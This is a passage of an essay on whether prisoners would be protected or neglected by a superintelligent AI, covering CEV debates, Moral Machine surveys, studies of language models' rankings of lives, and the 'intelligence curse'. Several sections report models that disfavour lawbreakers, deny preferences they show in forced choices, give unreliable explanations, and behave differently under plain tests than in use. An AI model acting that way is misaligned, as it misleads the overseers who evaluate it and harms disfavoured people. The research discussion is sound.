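Prisoners would have some influence, and they could use nearly all of it to avoid punishment. If influence added up, people outside prison would have to devote about one part in 690 of theirs to making prisoners suffer before they could outweigh the prisoners. Most people surely have wishes that matter more to them than making prisoners suffer, and prisoners' families and opponents of harsh punishment would side with the prisoners. An equal vote would give prisoners far more power than they have in politics now, but it would help them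 least where the wish to punish was strong and widespread.

### Giving people a say over wishes about them

Cederborg proposes limiting which wishes count. The AI should take a wish about a person into account only if the wish is a form of concern for that person's well-being, or if that person would approve of the AI doing so. The fanatics can then no longer threaten the heretics with hell, because the AI ignores the wish behind the threat.

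A prisoner would gain a great deal from this, because the AI would ignore a stranger's wish to see him suffer unless he agreed to it, but would give full weight to his mother's wish for him to be well. The victim's family would be protected in the same way if he wished to hurt them.

Many wishes about prisoners are hard to classify, though. A woman who wants her attacker kept away from her is making a wish about her own safety, but the AI can't grant it without doing something to him. A rule that ignored her wish would be intolerable. If the AI counted every wish described as self-protection, vengeful people would learn to describe theirs that way, although an AI that could read their motives might not be fooled. A judge who sincerely believes that suffering will improve a prisoner's character could also claim to care about the prisoner's well-being.

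The rule offers less protection against neglect. If people want the AI to spend its effort on their own families, that wish isn't about prisoners, so the rule doesn't affect it. The AI would still count prisoners' own wishes and those of anyone who cared about them. Cederborg claims that some influence of this kind is necessary for a safe AI, but he doesn't think it is sufficient.

In 2004, Rovner had already suggested something similar. He wanted a minority's belief in a right to have force "not over me, but over themselves". Yudkowsky answered that this would build individualism into the structure before humanity had chosen it. He said people could move from a collective process to an individual one but could never go back. Cederborg would reply that no individual can safely accept the collective process, because it acts on wishes about them that they have no real influence over. Cederborg's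 argument is stronger here. Losing the chance to reconsider some collective choices matters, but much less than the risk of an AI that sets out to hurt you because other people want it to.

### Would the wish for revenge survive?

Surveys can show how harshly people judge criminals today, but they can't measure what people would want after learning more and thinking for longer, which is what CEV depends on.

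In an example from Yudkowsky, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve and made up the reason. It would also find that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. If Fred hated less, his plan would horrify him, so the murder isn't part of his volition. In a gentler example on Arbital, someone who wants revenge on the Capulets changes their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.

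Better knowledge would probably remove many punitive wishes. Some people want long prison sentences because they think such sentences deter crime, or because they expect every released murderer to kill again, and the AI could correct them where they were wrong. Religious demands for punishment might also disappear. In the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one participant argues that Catholicism would not survive reflection, because it is false and a believer has to avoid certain true thoughts to keep believing it. If so, people should be at least as likely to give up a belief that God wants heretics to burn.

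But Fred is an easy case, because he already disapproves of his own hatred. A retributivist thinks wrongdoers deserve punishment even if it does no good, so evidence that prison doesn't deter anyone wouldn't change that view. If the retributivist also admires people who insist on justice, making him more like the person he wishes he were could strengthen his view.

Cederborg gives an example of someone who becomes harsher as he learns more. Jeff campaigns for animals and assumes that other people eat meat only because they don't know about factory farming. He then learns that most of them would keep eating it even if they were fully informed and had time to reflect, and concludes that they are bad people who deserve punishment. Similarly, someone who forgave a killer because they assumed he was sorry could decide that he deserves punishment after learning that he isn't.

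Yudkowsky also argues that hatred tends to cancel out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hate each other, and so do Indians and Pakistanis, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes add up. The argument works for hostility between groups of similar size. It is much less reassuring about anger at murderers, which could add up just as well as Gandhi's love because people in Belfast, Delhi and Karachi can all feel it towards the same few people.

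Yudkowsky doesn't offer evidence that most people are like Fred. He doubts that most people lack any yearning to be better, but calls his own grounds for this "worthless reasoning". Reflection would probably remove much of the cruelty, since few people want to be cruel and a lot of cruelty rests on mistakes. A calmer objection seems more likely to survive, such as that a murderer shouldn't enjoy a thousand years of life that his victim never had. This objection involves no hatred or factual error, and it would be enough to leave the murderer behind.

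### Leaving out people who can't bargain

Whoever controls the project may not want to count everyone. One argument for CEV is that people with different values could accept it without a fight. If that is its purpose, it only needs to count the wishes of people who could cause trouble. A commenter in *Superintelligence 23*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, says the rational aim is to count only "the smallest possible group that includes ourselves".

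Another commenter, writing under the Arbital page, makes a subtler version of the case, arguing that equal weight for every living person would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved in AI. If the aim is to prevent conflict, it seems more natural to give each person enough influence to keep them in the agreement. On that basis, a head of state might get a very large share and a prisoner would get nothing, because the prisoner has no laboratory, army or money to withhold.

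Some of Arbital's own arguments support the same conclusion. Arbital leaves animals out of the extrapolation base partly because they aren't sponsoring the project and aren't likely to get angry about it. It lets the living decide later whether to include the dead, because dead people, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, can't object. A long-term prisoner might well be angry, but the people running an AI project could ignore him almost as safely as they could ignore the dead.

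Arbital gives other reasons for including powerless people. Ignoring the living seems much worse than ignoring the dead, and the living will be present in the future that the AI creates. Relatives of anyone excluded might take offence. Including powerless people also keeps the boundary of who counts simple. These reasons all apply to prisoners, although the one about relatives is weak for a prisoner whose family has stopped visiting.

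The simplicity of the boundary is probably the reason most likely to persuade someone with power. People who distrust one another can agree on "everyone alive" quickly and check fairly easily whether the AI's instructions respect it. Once one group is excluded, every other group has to worry about being next. Leaving out the 11.7 million prisoners would also make everybody else's vote worth only 0.145 per cent more, which is too little to justify reopening an agreement, even for the powerful.

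This argument works better as a defense of an equal agreement that already exists than as an explanation of why powerful people would make one. It is hard to think of any large bargain in which the parties gave everyone on Earth equal weight. If a few governments and companies settle the matter among themselves, they are more likely to divide influence according to what each could do to the others.

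Prisoners could still do well without a vote if the people who had one cared about them. The voters might even restore their vote. But under a pure bargain this would depend on other people's goodwill, and prisoners receive less of it than almost anyone.

### Counting only the best people

A selective base is meant to produce better values, not to give more power to those who already have it. The AI might extrapolate the values only of people with a record of wisdom or kindness or, as a rough substitute, living winners of the science Nobel Prizes. Reading a few hundred minds in detail would be much easier than reading eight billion. A small group would also contain fewer contradictions, so the process would be more likely to produce an answer. If the group were well chosen, it might include nobody who wanted a hell.

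Yudkowsky strongly dislikes weighting people by wisdom, which he says smacks of disenfranchisement. He argues that programmers who define wisdom themselves are taking over the world by proxy, and that Al-Qaeda's programmers would also choose people they considered wise. If even the best people alive aren't good enough, the AI would have to extrapolate them further, and at that point he sees no reason not to extrapolate everyone. If most people turned out not to be nice even after extrapolation, he would consider a more selective fallback as a last resort, such as an imaginary civilisation of varied people who are all about as nice as the nicest 1 per cent.

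Nobel Prizes are a poor guide to character. Success in science depends on intelligence and persistence, and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is already based on what people would want if they were more intelligent. The winners also come disproportionately from a few rich countries, and very few of them are likely to know much about prison.

It is less obvious that prisoners themselves should prefer the universal base, because their own votes would be a tiny part of the total and their fate would depend mostly on what everyone else wanted. A prisoner who cared only about his own future might do better if the AI followed the wishes of a thousand kind people who oppose cruel punishment than if it followed those of all humanity. But he wouldn't choose the thousand, and a committee looking for the best people in the world would probably begin by excluding anyone who had killed somebody.

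## Whose lives people and language models rank lower

No existing AI can work out what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. Today's language models learn from what people write and how people rate their answers. Much of what people say about criminals is harsh, so a superintelligence trained in a similar way might learn to value a prisoner's life less than other lives.

### The criminal, the dog and the cat

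The largest collection of evidence on how people rank lives comes from an online game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, each about a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The player saw two possible outcomes, each killing a group of one to five characters, and chose the one they preferred. The game's 20 characters included a baby in a pushchair, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

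The game varied nine factors at once, such as the characters' age and sex and whether they were crossing the road legally. The researchers measured the effect of age as the probability that players spared the younger group minus the probability that they spared the older one, averaged over everything else that varied. The difference was 0.49. Each of these scenarios set younger characters against older ones, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and players must have spared the young about 74.5 per cent of the time and the old about 25.5 per cent.

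Awad and colleagues compared how often players spared a single character of each type with how often they spared one ordinary adult. A girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than an adult's. The criminal ranked seventeenth out of eighteen, just below the dog and above the cat.

That doesn't prove that most people would run over a criminal to save a dog. The ranking compares the characters with an ordinary adult, not with each other. Dogs were always weighed against humans in the scenarios about species, while criminals were always weighed against people the designers had placed above them in the scenarios about social value. Players also knew nothing about the criminal except the label, so they might have pictured a murderer or a shoplifter.

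Awad and colleagues grouped the criminal with the homeless person as having "low social value", though they said they were describing common perceptions and did not endorse valuing any human above another. Their main result on social status compares homeless people with executives and leaves out criminals, so the experiment's evidence about attitudes to criminals comes mainly from the criminal's place in the ranking.

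The players were volunteers, and probably more comfortable with technology than most people. But people like that also write much of the internet, so their views may be more common in a language model's training data than in the world's population. Players from richer countries with stronger institutions were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally, which is also worrying for prisoners because those countries probably supply a large share of the training data.

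### When equal treatment is an option

The game gave players no way to answer that every life counts equally. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how engineers should program self-driving cars. Some had to choose which of two groups to save, while others could also choose to have the car treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9 per cent chose it.

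Awad and colleagues replied that the wording favoured equality, because the two unequal options mentioned killing and the equal one didn't. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study, where the equal option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent). Lawfulness was the exception, with 53.1 per cent wanting the car to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers.

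After the Moral Machine game, players could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment in the middle, and 585,531 people moved at least one. In their slider answers, the preference for saving high-status people disappeared, but the preference for saving people who crossed the street legally stayed strong.

The two teams disagreed about method, but both found that when people can choose equality, many drop their preference for the rich over the poor, while far fewer drop their preference for the law-abiding. This suggests that more reflection would not automatically remove the prejudice against prisoners.

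The lawbreakers in these questions were jaywalkers, though, and a jaywalker helps to cause the accident that kills them. Someone could think that a pedestrian who ignores a red light should bear the risk, but that a man convicted of robbery years ago deserves the same protection as anyone else when he crosses on green. But robbery is much worse than jaywalking, so people might rank his life lower for that reason. The surveys don't show which consideration would matter more to people.

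### What language models choose

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on written descriptions of the same kind of accident. Most of the models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. GPT-4 also favoured law-abiding people and people of higher status, and its preferences were often stronger than people's. Llama 2 slightly favoured lawbreakers, and PaLM 2 slightly favoured people of low status.

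The models' explanations were not always reliable. Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain cases in which it had saved less fit people. Its explanation was often that fewer people would die, even though the two groups were the same size. If a model ranked prisoners lower, its explanation might be just as unreliable.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) reports a later, larger test of 52 models. The effect of lawfulness is the probability of sparing a pedestrian who crosses legally minus the probability of sparing one who doesn't. Because exactly one of the two survives, an effect of *e* means that the lawbreaker survives in (1 − *e*)/2 of cases.

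| Who chose | Effect of lawfulness | Lawbreaker survives, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3 to 0.4 | 30 to 35% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 version | 0.7 | 15% |
| GPT-3.5, later versions | about 0 | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Most GPT-4o versions | 0.8 | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 15% |

GPT-4o spared lawbreakers about a third as often as people did. Training can evidently turn a moderate human preference into something close to a rule. It can also remove a strong preference within a few months, as an update to GPT-3.5 did. A prisoner whose treatment depended on a model's values could be much better or worse off after an update that had nothing to do with prisons.

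Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku reversed the human preference for people of high status, favouring those of low status by about as much. This preference may not extend to prisoners, because the scenarios put criminals in the same category as homeless people, and a model could favour one group and disfavour the other. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), which extended the test to more than 100 languages, also includes a criminal among its characters and uses a single measure of social status.

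*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) includes a choice between saving two men and saving two criminals. In one recorded answer, the model took "men" to mean law-abiding citizens and chose to save them. Its stated reasons were that this preserved innocent life and avoided interfering with the justice system. The second reason is odd, since an ordinary criminal sentence doesn't include being left to die. A single answer can't show how often models choose this way, but it does show that a model may treat the word "criminal" as decisive with little other information.

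The newest replication covers 75 model configurations. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, measured the distance *D* between each model's nine preferences and the human averages, and found that it shrinks as the model's size *S* grows:

*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is about 21 per cent closer to human preferences, so halving the distance would take a model roughly a thousand times as large. Size accounts for only half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering are also closer, especially when they are small.

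Takemoto describes a shorter distance from human preferences as better alignment, but it is better only if those preferences are good. A model that matched the average player exactly would rank criminals near the bottom, so prisoners would have no reason to want one. The distance doesn't directly measure how a model ranks criminals, because they are not one of the nine factors.

### Putting an exchange rate on lives

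Car accidents test only some of a model's values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to map all of them by giving 23 models pairs of outcomes and asking which they preferred. The 500 outcomes included getting a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers asked each question in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

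They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. In their method, each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ*, because a model doesn't always give the same answer. The chance that it prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If they differ by as much as the combined spread, it is 84 per cent. These numbers fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also contradicted themselves less, and the largest went round in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1 per cent of the cases checked.

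To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people, *N*, and fitted a curve for each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o's measured exchange rate was about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and those in China well above those in the United States. If someone asks the model directly, its answer may be that it has no such preference.

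The large exchange rates partly reflect how they are calculated. A rate of ten to one could come from a strong prejudice, or from a weak one in a model that gives little weight to the number of people involved. If two countries have the same *a*, the rate between them is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*, so a rate of ten to one needs a difference of only 2.3 times *a*. Suppose that the combined spread is 1. If *a* is 0.2, meaning that the number of people has little effect on the model's choices, it would reach ten to one by choosing one Japanese life over one American life 68 per cent of the time. If *a* is 1, it would have to do so 99 per cent of the time.

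Even so, a model that had simply absorbed the prejudices of rich countries would probably not rank lives in Pakistan above lives in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models' values grow more alike because their training data overlaps, but they leave open what the models are converging on.

GPT-4o was given both kinds of test. It favoured lives in some poorer countries, and it ranked lawbreakers' lives much lower than people do. Long-term prisoners are usually poor and have all been convicted of breaking the law, so the first result suggests that GPT-4o would rank them higher and the second that it would rank them lower. There seems to be no published exchange rate for prisoners that would show which is right.

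Pirate Wires (2025), an opinionated technology magazine, published a rerun of the experiment on models current in October 2025, with comparisons by race, sex and immigration status. Only Grok 4 Fast ranked lives roughly equally across race and sex. Immigration status is more like a criminal record than nationality is, because it also divides people by legal standing, but an immigrant without papers may have committed no crime.

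*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) applies a related test to more recent models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ranks people, companies and countries by the models' choices, and reports clear differences in whom the models favour and trust. The questions ask, for example, which of two people the model cares about more, or whose growing influence it would welcome. They don't ask whose life it would save, and the people are all prominent. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the dashboard, also drops any answer in which a model refuses to choose, so the rankings don't count refusals made because a model values both people equally.

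### Does a forced choice reveal anything?

Small changes to the question can shrink the exchange rates. A model told that ten people in some country have been saved from a fatal illness may infer how many people there were ill. One critic reran the test with wording that made clear the people would otherwise die, and GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. In another experiment, when GPT-4o could choose a neutral option, it consistently valued lives equally whatever the nationality. The human volunteers in Bigman and Gray's surveys did much the same for men and women.

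One of the researchers behind the original experiment replied that new wording describes a different state of the world, so a different answer needn't be inconsistent. He accepted that the models don't have a single utility function. He also said that letting a model reason before it answered brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one. That is encouraging, since an AI making important decisions would presumably reason first, but it also means that the most shocking numbers come from snap judgements.

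*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) is the most thorough test of how stable models' rankings of lives are. It collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. It asked some questions plainly and put others inside a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens (a few hundred words) before choosing.

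The task changed the exchange rates between outcomes, including lives in different regions, by a factor of 2.47 at the median. A rate of ten to one would become about four to one or 25 to one, so the bias would be much smaller or larger but would not disappear. The order of broad categories stayed mostly the same, but the order within a category changed a lot, particularly in questions about harm and fairness between groups. How a model ranks prisoners against other people is the kind of question on which its answers are least stable.

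Trhlik and colleagues also compared how models ranked 15 countries on traits such as having better "vibes" or more beautiful people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least sensitive, with 15. Greater ability therefore doesn't seem to make a model's values more fixed. When asked the plain question, all five models favoured richer countries more than they did on average, so a safety test that used only that question would have given a misleading picture of how they behave in use.

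It is also unclear how far these choices predict what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* reports that a model's ranking of values predicted its choices in new pairs with 62.4 per cent accuracy for o4-mini, the lowest score, and 88.1 per cent for Grok 4, the highest, where guessing would score 50. But rewriting a borderline request to appeal to the values a model ranked highest generally did not change whether it refused.

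The critics have the stronger argument about precise numbers. The estimate that GPT-4o would let ten Americans die to save one person in Japan is too unreliable to plan around. But an unstable preference can still do harm. An AI might treat prisoners equally when a researcher asks about them, then rank them last when it drafts a hospital's waiting list. That would be dangerous partly because the good test result would reassure people.

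### Six models vote on releasing prisoners

An informal trial put a question about prisoners directly. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models considered a world in which superintelligence had made people immortal, ended scarcity and learned to prevent all crime. They had to decide what to do with existing prisoners, including those serving life. The eight options were:

- keep them in prison for ever;
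- keep them for 100 years;
- release only minor offenders;
- release everyone after forcibly "re-aligning" their minds;
- release everyone unconditionally;
- banish them to another planet;
- humiliate them to please their victims;
- let the victims decide.

All six models eventually voted for unconditional release. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5 first chose forced re-alignment but switched after reading the arguments of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Claude compared changing a person's mind without consent to an involuntary lobotomy. GPT-5.4 argued that if the superintelligence could already stop every crime, altering prisoners' minds would protect nobody. Several models supported offering voluntary therapy. Kimi K2.5 described the prisoners as products of scarcity and systemic failure.

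The unanimous result is less impressive than it looks because the six models read one another's arguments and so did not reach their answers independently. Half of them began by favouring something they later called a violation of personhood. The question also stipulated that crime was impossible, which removed the most practical reason for keeping anyone in prison. The models mostly treated punishment for its own sake as vengeance, a view that many people would reject.

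The question also did not test whether prisoners would receive the benefits, because its scenario made all humans immortal, including prisoners. A model that voted to free every prisoner in that scenario could still choose to give prisoners a new drug last in reality.

The models gave much more generous answers about prisoners than earlier models gave about jaywalkers. This may be because they were different models, but the choice was different too. In the car scenarios somebody had to die, whereas in a world without scarcity nobody loses their life or their income because a prisoner goes free. Sharing the gains of a superintelligence should be more like the second case, because including prisoners would add so little to the total cost. Prisoners are most at risk of being left out early on, while treatments are scarce and a person or an AI has to decide who goes first.

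### Rules written by developers

Mazeika and colleagues propose training models to replace the values they happen to learn with the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group chosen at random to represent the public. They simulated an assembly using American census data, and a model trained on its preferences showed less political bias, even in situations that were not in its training data.

A randomly chosen assembly would give prisoners little direct protection. About half of one per cent of Americans are incarcerated, so an assembly of 100 people would include no prisoners about 59 per cent of the time, even if the organisers included prisons in the draw. The other members might argue for prisoners, but the surveys about lawbreakers give no reason to count on it.

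Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, lists fairness, equality and the rule of law among the things Claude should weigh, without ranking them. These values don't conflict for most people, but they can for a prisoner. If a prison denies a man a treatment that everyone outside receives, equality is a reason for Claude to object, and respect for legal authority is a reason to leave the decision to the prison.

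In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving said that, when an accident is unavoidable, the car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. It also said that those who create a risk on the road must not sacrifice those who had no part in it. Under these rules, who caused the present danger can matter but what someone did years ago doesn't, so a murderer crossing on green would have the same protection as a doctor beside him.

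That is the right distinction for prisoners, but it would be harder for a superintelligence to apply than for a self-driving car. Bigman and Gray point out that a car can treat people equally by not detecting who they are. An AI that allocates medicine or money will usually have people's records, and in a prison it will know that every patient is a prisoner. Its rules would therefore have to state that a conviction doesn't lower a person's claim to treatment.

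## The intelligence curse and people whose work nobody needs

A rule that protects prisoners lasts only while governments and companies are willing to keep it. If a superintelligence obeys the people who control it, they will have machines that can do everyone else's job, and they may have less reason to care what happens to everyone else.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and firms will stop investing in people once AI makes human work unnecessary. They call this the intelligence curse and say it could leave most of humanity poor and powerless. Prisoners offer a rare test of the idea, because states already house and feed millions of them while getting very little work in return.

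### Why states and firms invest in people

Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after people out of self-interest, because people bring in taxes or profits or can threaten the organisations' hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that wants more revenue needs citizens who earn more, so it builds schools and roads and sets up courts that protect property. Companies do something similar when workers are scarce. Some Silicon Valley firms, for example, do their engineers' laundry because an unhappy engineer could leave for a competitor.

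Laine, who first made the argument in a December 2024 essay, gives three reasons why states have treated people better over the past few centuries. Enlightenment ideas spread, countries became rich enough to help the poor, and states gained an incentive to care about freedom and education. AI should make countries richer, and its effect on their ideals is hard to predict, but it could remove that incentive completely.

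The economist Anton Korinek describes the same history with three formulas. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), *Y* is output, *A* is technology and *F* is whatever turns inputs into output. Before industry, the inputs were land *T* and labour *L*:

*Y* = *A* *F*(*T*, *L*)

Land was fixed, so each extra person added less than the last, and the population grew until people earned just enough to survive. In purely economic terms, one more person was dispensable. The Industrial Revolution replaced land with machines and other capital, *K*:

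*Y* = *A* *F*(*K*, *L*)

People could build more machines but not more workers, so labour became the scarce input, and its average return rose about twentyfold. Korinek's last formula is for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and with robots that can do the physical work:

*Y* = *A* *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

Here *M* stands for AI and robots. Because *L* and *M* are added together, an employer will never pay a person more than a machine costs to do the same work. A machine doesn't need food or housing, so the price of its work could fall below what a person needs to live on.

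The formula assumes that nobody minds whether a person or a machine does the work, but some people will. Most parents would prefer a human teacher, for example. Drago and Laine reply that someone still has to pay the teacher. A state that expects no taxes from the children when they grow up has no financial reason to fund the school, and parents without wages can't fund it themselves.

"The Intelligence Curse" predicts that large office employers will first stop hiring junior staff and then lay people off level by level. Governments would come to rely on taxing AI companies, and those companies would want the money spent on power stations and chips. A country could tax the companies to support everyone else, but it might then fall behind a rival that didn't.

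AI would also weaken people's ability to threaten the powerful. A government that needs human soldiers and officials has to worry about a mutiny or a strike. Drago and Laine compare this to ancient warfare, when bronze was so scarce that a small elite in chariots could own all the good weapons and rule everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm armies of ordinary men, and power became more widely spread. An army of robots, like the chariots, could let a small elite rule everyone else.

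### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money without needing many workers. Economists call them rentier states because they live on rent from a resource such as oil. These countries tend to grow slowly and stay poor, a pattern known as the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than $24 trillion of minerals in the ground, yet an estimated 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

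Researchers dispute how general the resource curse is, despite having published hundreds of studies of its political side since 2001 (Ross 2015, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*). *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) gives one reason for the disagreement. Most studies find that oil and minerals make health and education worse, but many of them compare resource-rich countries with others that have the same income per head. Because oil itself raises that income, these studies compare a poor country that struck oil with one that grew rich by other means, which makes the oil country's schools look bad. A few studies that avoid this mistake find that resources help.

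The effect also seems to vary widely between countries. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

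Eibl and Hertog think fear explains the difference. Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them, and used clinics and schools to win over its supporters. Eibl and Hertog found the same pattern when they compared countries worldwide. Fifteen years after such a threat began, secondary-school enrolment in oil-rich states was 15 percentage points higher than in oil-rich states without one, though the evidence on primary schools was mixed. Separatist movements didn't have this effect, apparently because governments treat them as a military problem.

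This is discouraging for prisoners, because Oman's rulers bought off people who might have taken the capital. Prisoners can riot, but a government can surround a prison far more easily than a rebel province, so it has little reason to buy them off with better medicine. Drago and Laine doubt that rebellion would work for anyone once a state had AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

Norway is the usual counterexample. About 30 per cent of its government's revenue comes from oil, and it has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a national fund, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press when it found the oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

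A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything about institutions. The objection is fair, and Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better pair. Norway is also weak evidence because most of the other 70 per cent of its revenue comes from an ordinary economy in which people work, so its government has never had to decide how to treat a population it didn't need. Norway does show that a government can receive a huge income from something other than its citizens' labour and still spend it on them. Its prisoners can vote, and its prisons are among the most humane in the world.

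### Unequal for ever, but perhaps not poor

Laine's essay also predicted that inequality would become fixed. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, restates the argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. After the singularity, AI does all the work, including starting companies, and gives everyone equally good investment advice. All fortunes grow at the same rate, so someone who begins a thousand times richer than his neighbour stays a thousand times richer, possibly for ever if nobody dies of old age.

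The gap could widen. When rich people buy more machines today, each machine earns a little less because there are only so many workers to use them, and wages go up. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would remove this limit on inequality, and that a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

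The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If all income came from capital, income would be at least as unequal as wealth. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own, and most long-term prisoners are surely among them.

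But a person can be a million times poorer than someone else without being poor. If American billionaires owned $6 trillion and split 1 per cent of it equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $7.40. If the billionaires' wealth first doubled 16 times, the same 1 per cent would come to about $485,000 each. Those 16 doublings would take a few years in an economy that doubled every few months.

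Alexander lists eight reasons why Laine's prediction might fail. The first is that AI kills everyone. He also thinks it "pretty likely" that voters would tax the rich heavily once the economy no longer needed investors and voters faced the prospect of immortal, unemployed plutocrats. The rich might also divide their fortunes among enormous numbers of children. They might colonise the galaxy and, with 400 billion stars among today's 3,000 billionaires, have to compete for settlers by offering them a good life. Or everyone might move into virtual worlds where extra money buys very little.

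In one of his scenarios, everyone receives $50,000 a year, and investments grow a thousandfold in a year during the early boom. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later. If a prisoner's first payment came a year late, after the boom had ended, he would have $50,000. Missing payments for a short period at the start could therefore cost him more than missing them for decades later on.

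By January 2026 Alexander was even less worried. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* says that a few oligarchs would capture everything in only a narrow range of outcomes, a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and limitless plenty. Alexander argues that even then you would be fine, and would at worst own a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth.

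Alexander is partly joking, but his serious point is that one generous person might be enough. If each of 3,000 billionaires had a one in a thousand chance of independently deciding to provide for prisoners, the chance that at least one would do it would be 95 per cent. At one in ten thousand it would be only 26 per cent, and billionaires who share a culture don't decide independently. Murderers are also among the last people most donors would choose to help, and even a willing donor would need the prison's permission to reach them.

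### Whether power follows money

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, objected in 2026 that law, democracy and rights don't simply follow capital. Plenty of history supports him. Voters without property have won the vote and then taxed people who had a lot, and courts regularly rule against governments that could ignore them by force. Drago and Laine partly agree, saying that cultures and institutions are powerful and slow to change. But they expect incentives to outweigh them in the long run, and think a country that treats its people well may lose to one that spends everything on machines.

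Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejects the premise that people will become unnecessary. His 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* proposes giving every person a superintelligent assistant that works for them day and night. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power by auction. Zuckerberg expects people to use these assistants to start businesses and invent things, and he predicts that employment will grow over time. He finds it strange that anyone who expects AI to destroy most jobs would rush to build it.

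Drago and Laine also want AI in the hands of ordinary people, so they would welcome some of this, but it doesn't fully answer their argument. If my assistant can run a bakery without me, so can yours, and neither of us can charge much for the service. The shop, the oven and the computing power would still be scarce, and Zuckerberg's auction would sell the extra computing power to whoever could pay. Meta would also profit from supplying everyone.

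Most prisons ban smartphones and restrict the internet, so a free assistant for billions of people would not reach many prisoners unless prisons changed their rules. A prisoner who did get one could use it to study, draft an appeal or learn what treatment he was entitled to, which might help him a great deal. Zuckerberg warns that trusting an absolute power to provide for people has not ended well in the past, and prisoners already have to trust such a power for their meals.

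### Why owning capital might not help

Some people in Silicon Valley have responded to this by trying to get rich before it is too late. Fernando Borretti thinks they are wasting their time. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026), he describes a future economy as a pyramid, with AI doing all the work at the bottom, the state at the top, and in between a thin layer of shareholders who do nothing that the state or the AI needs.

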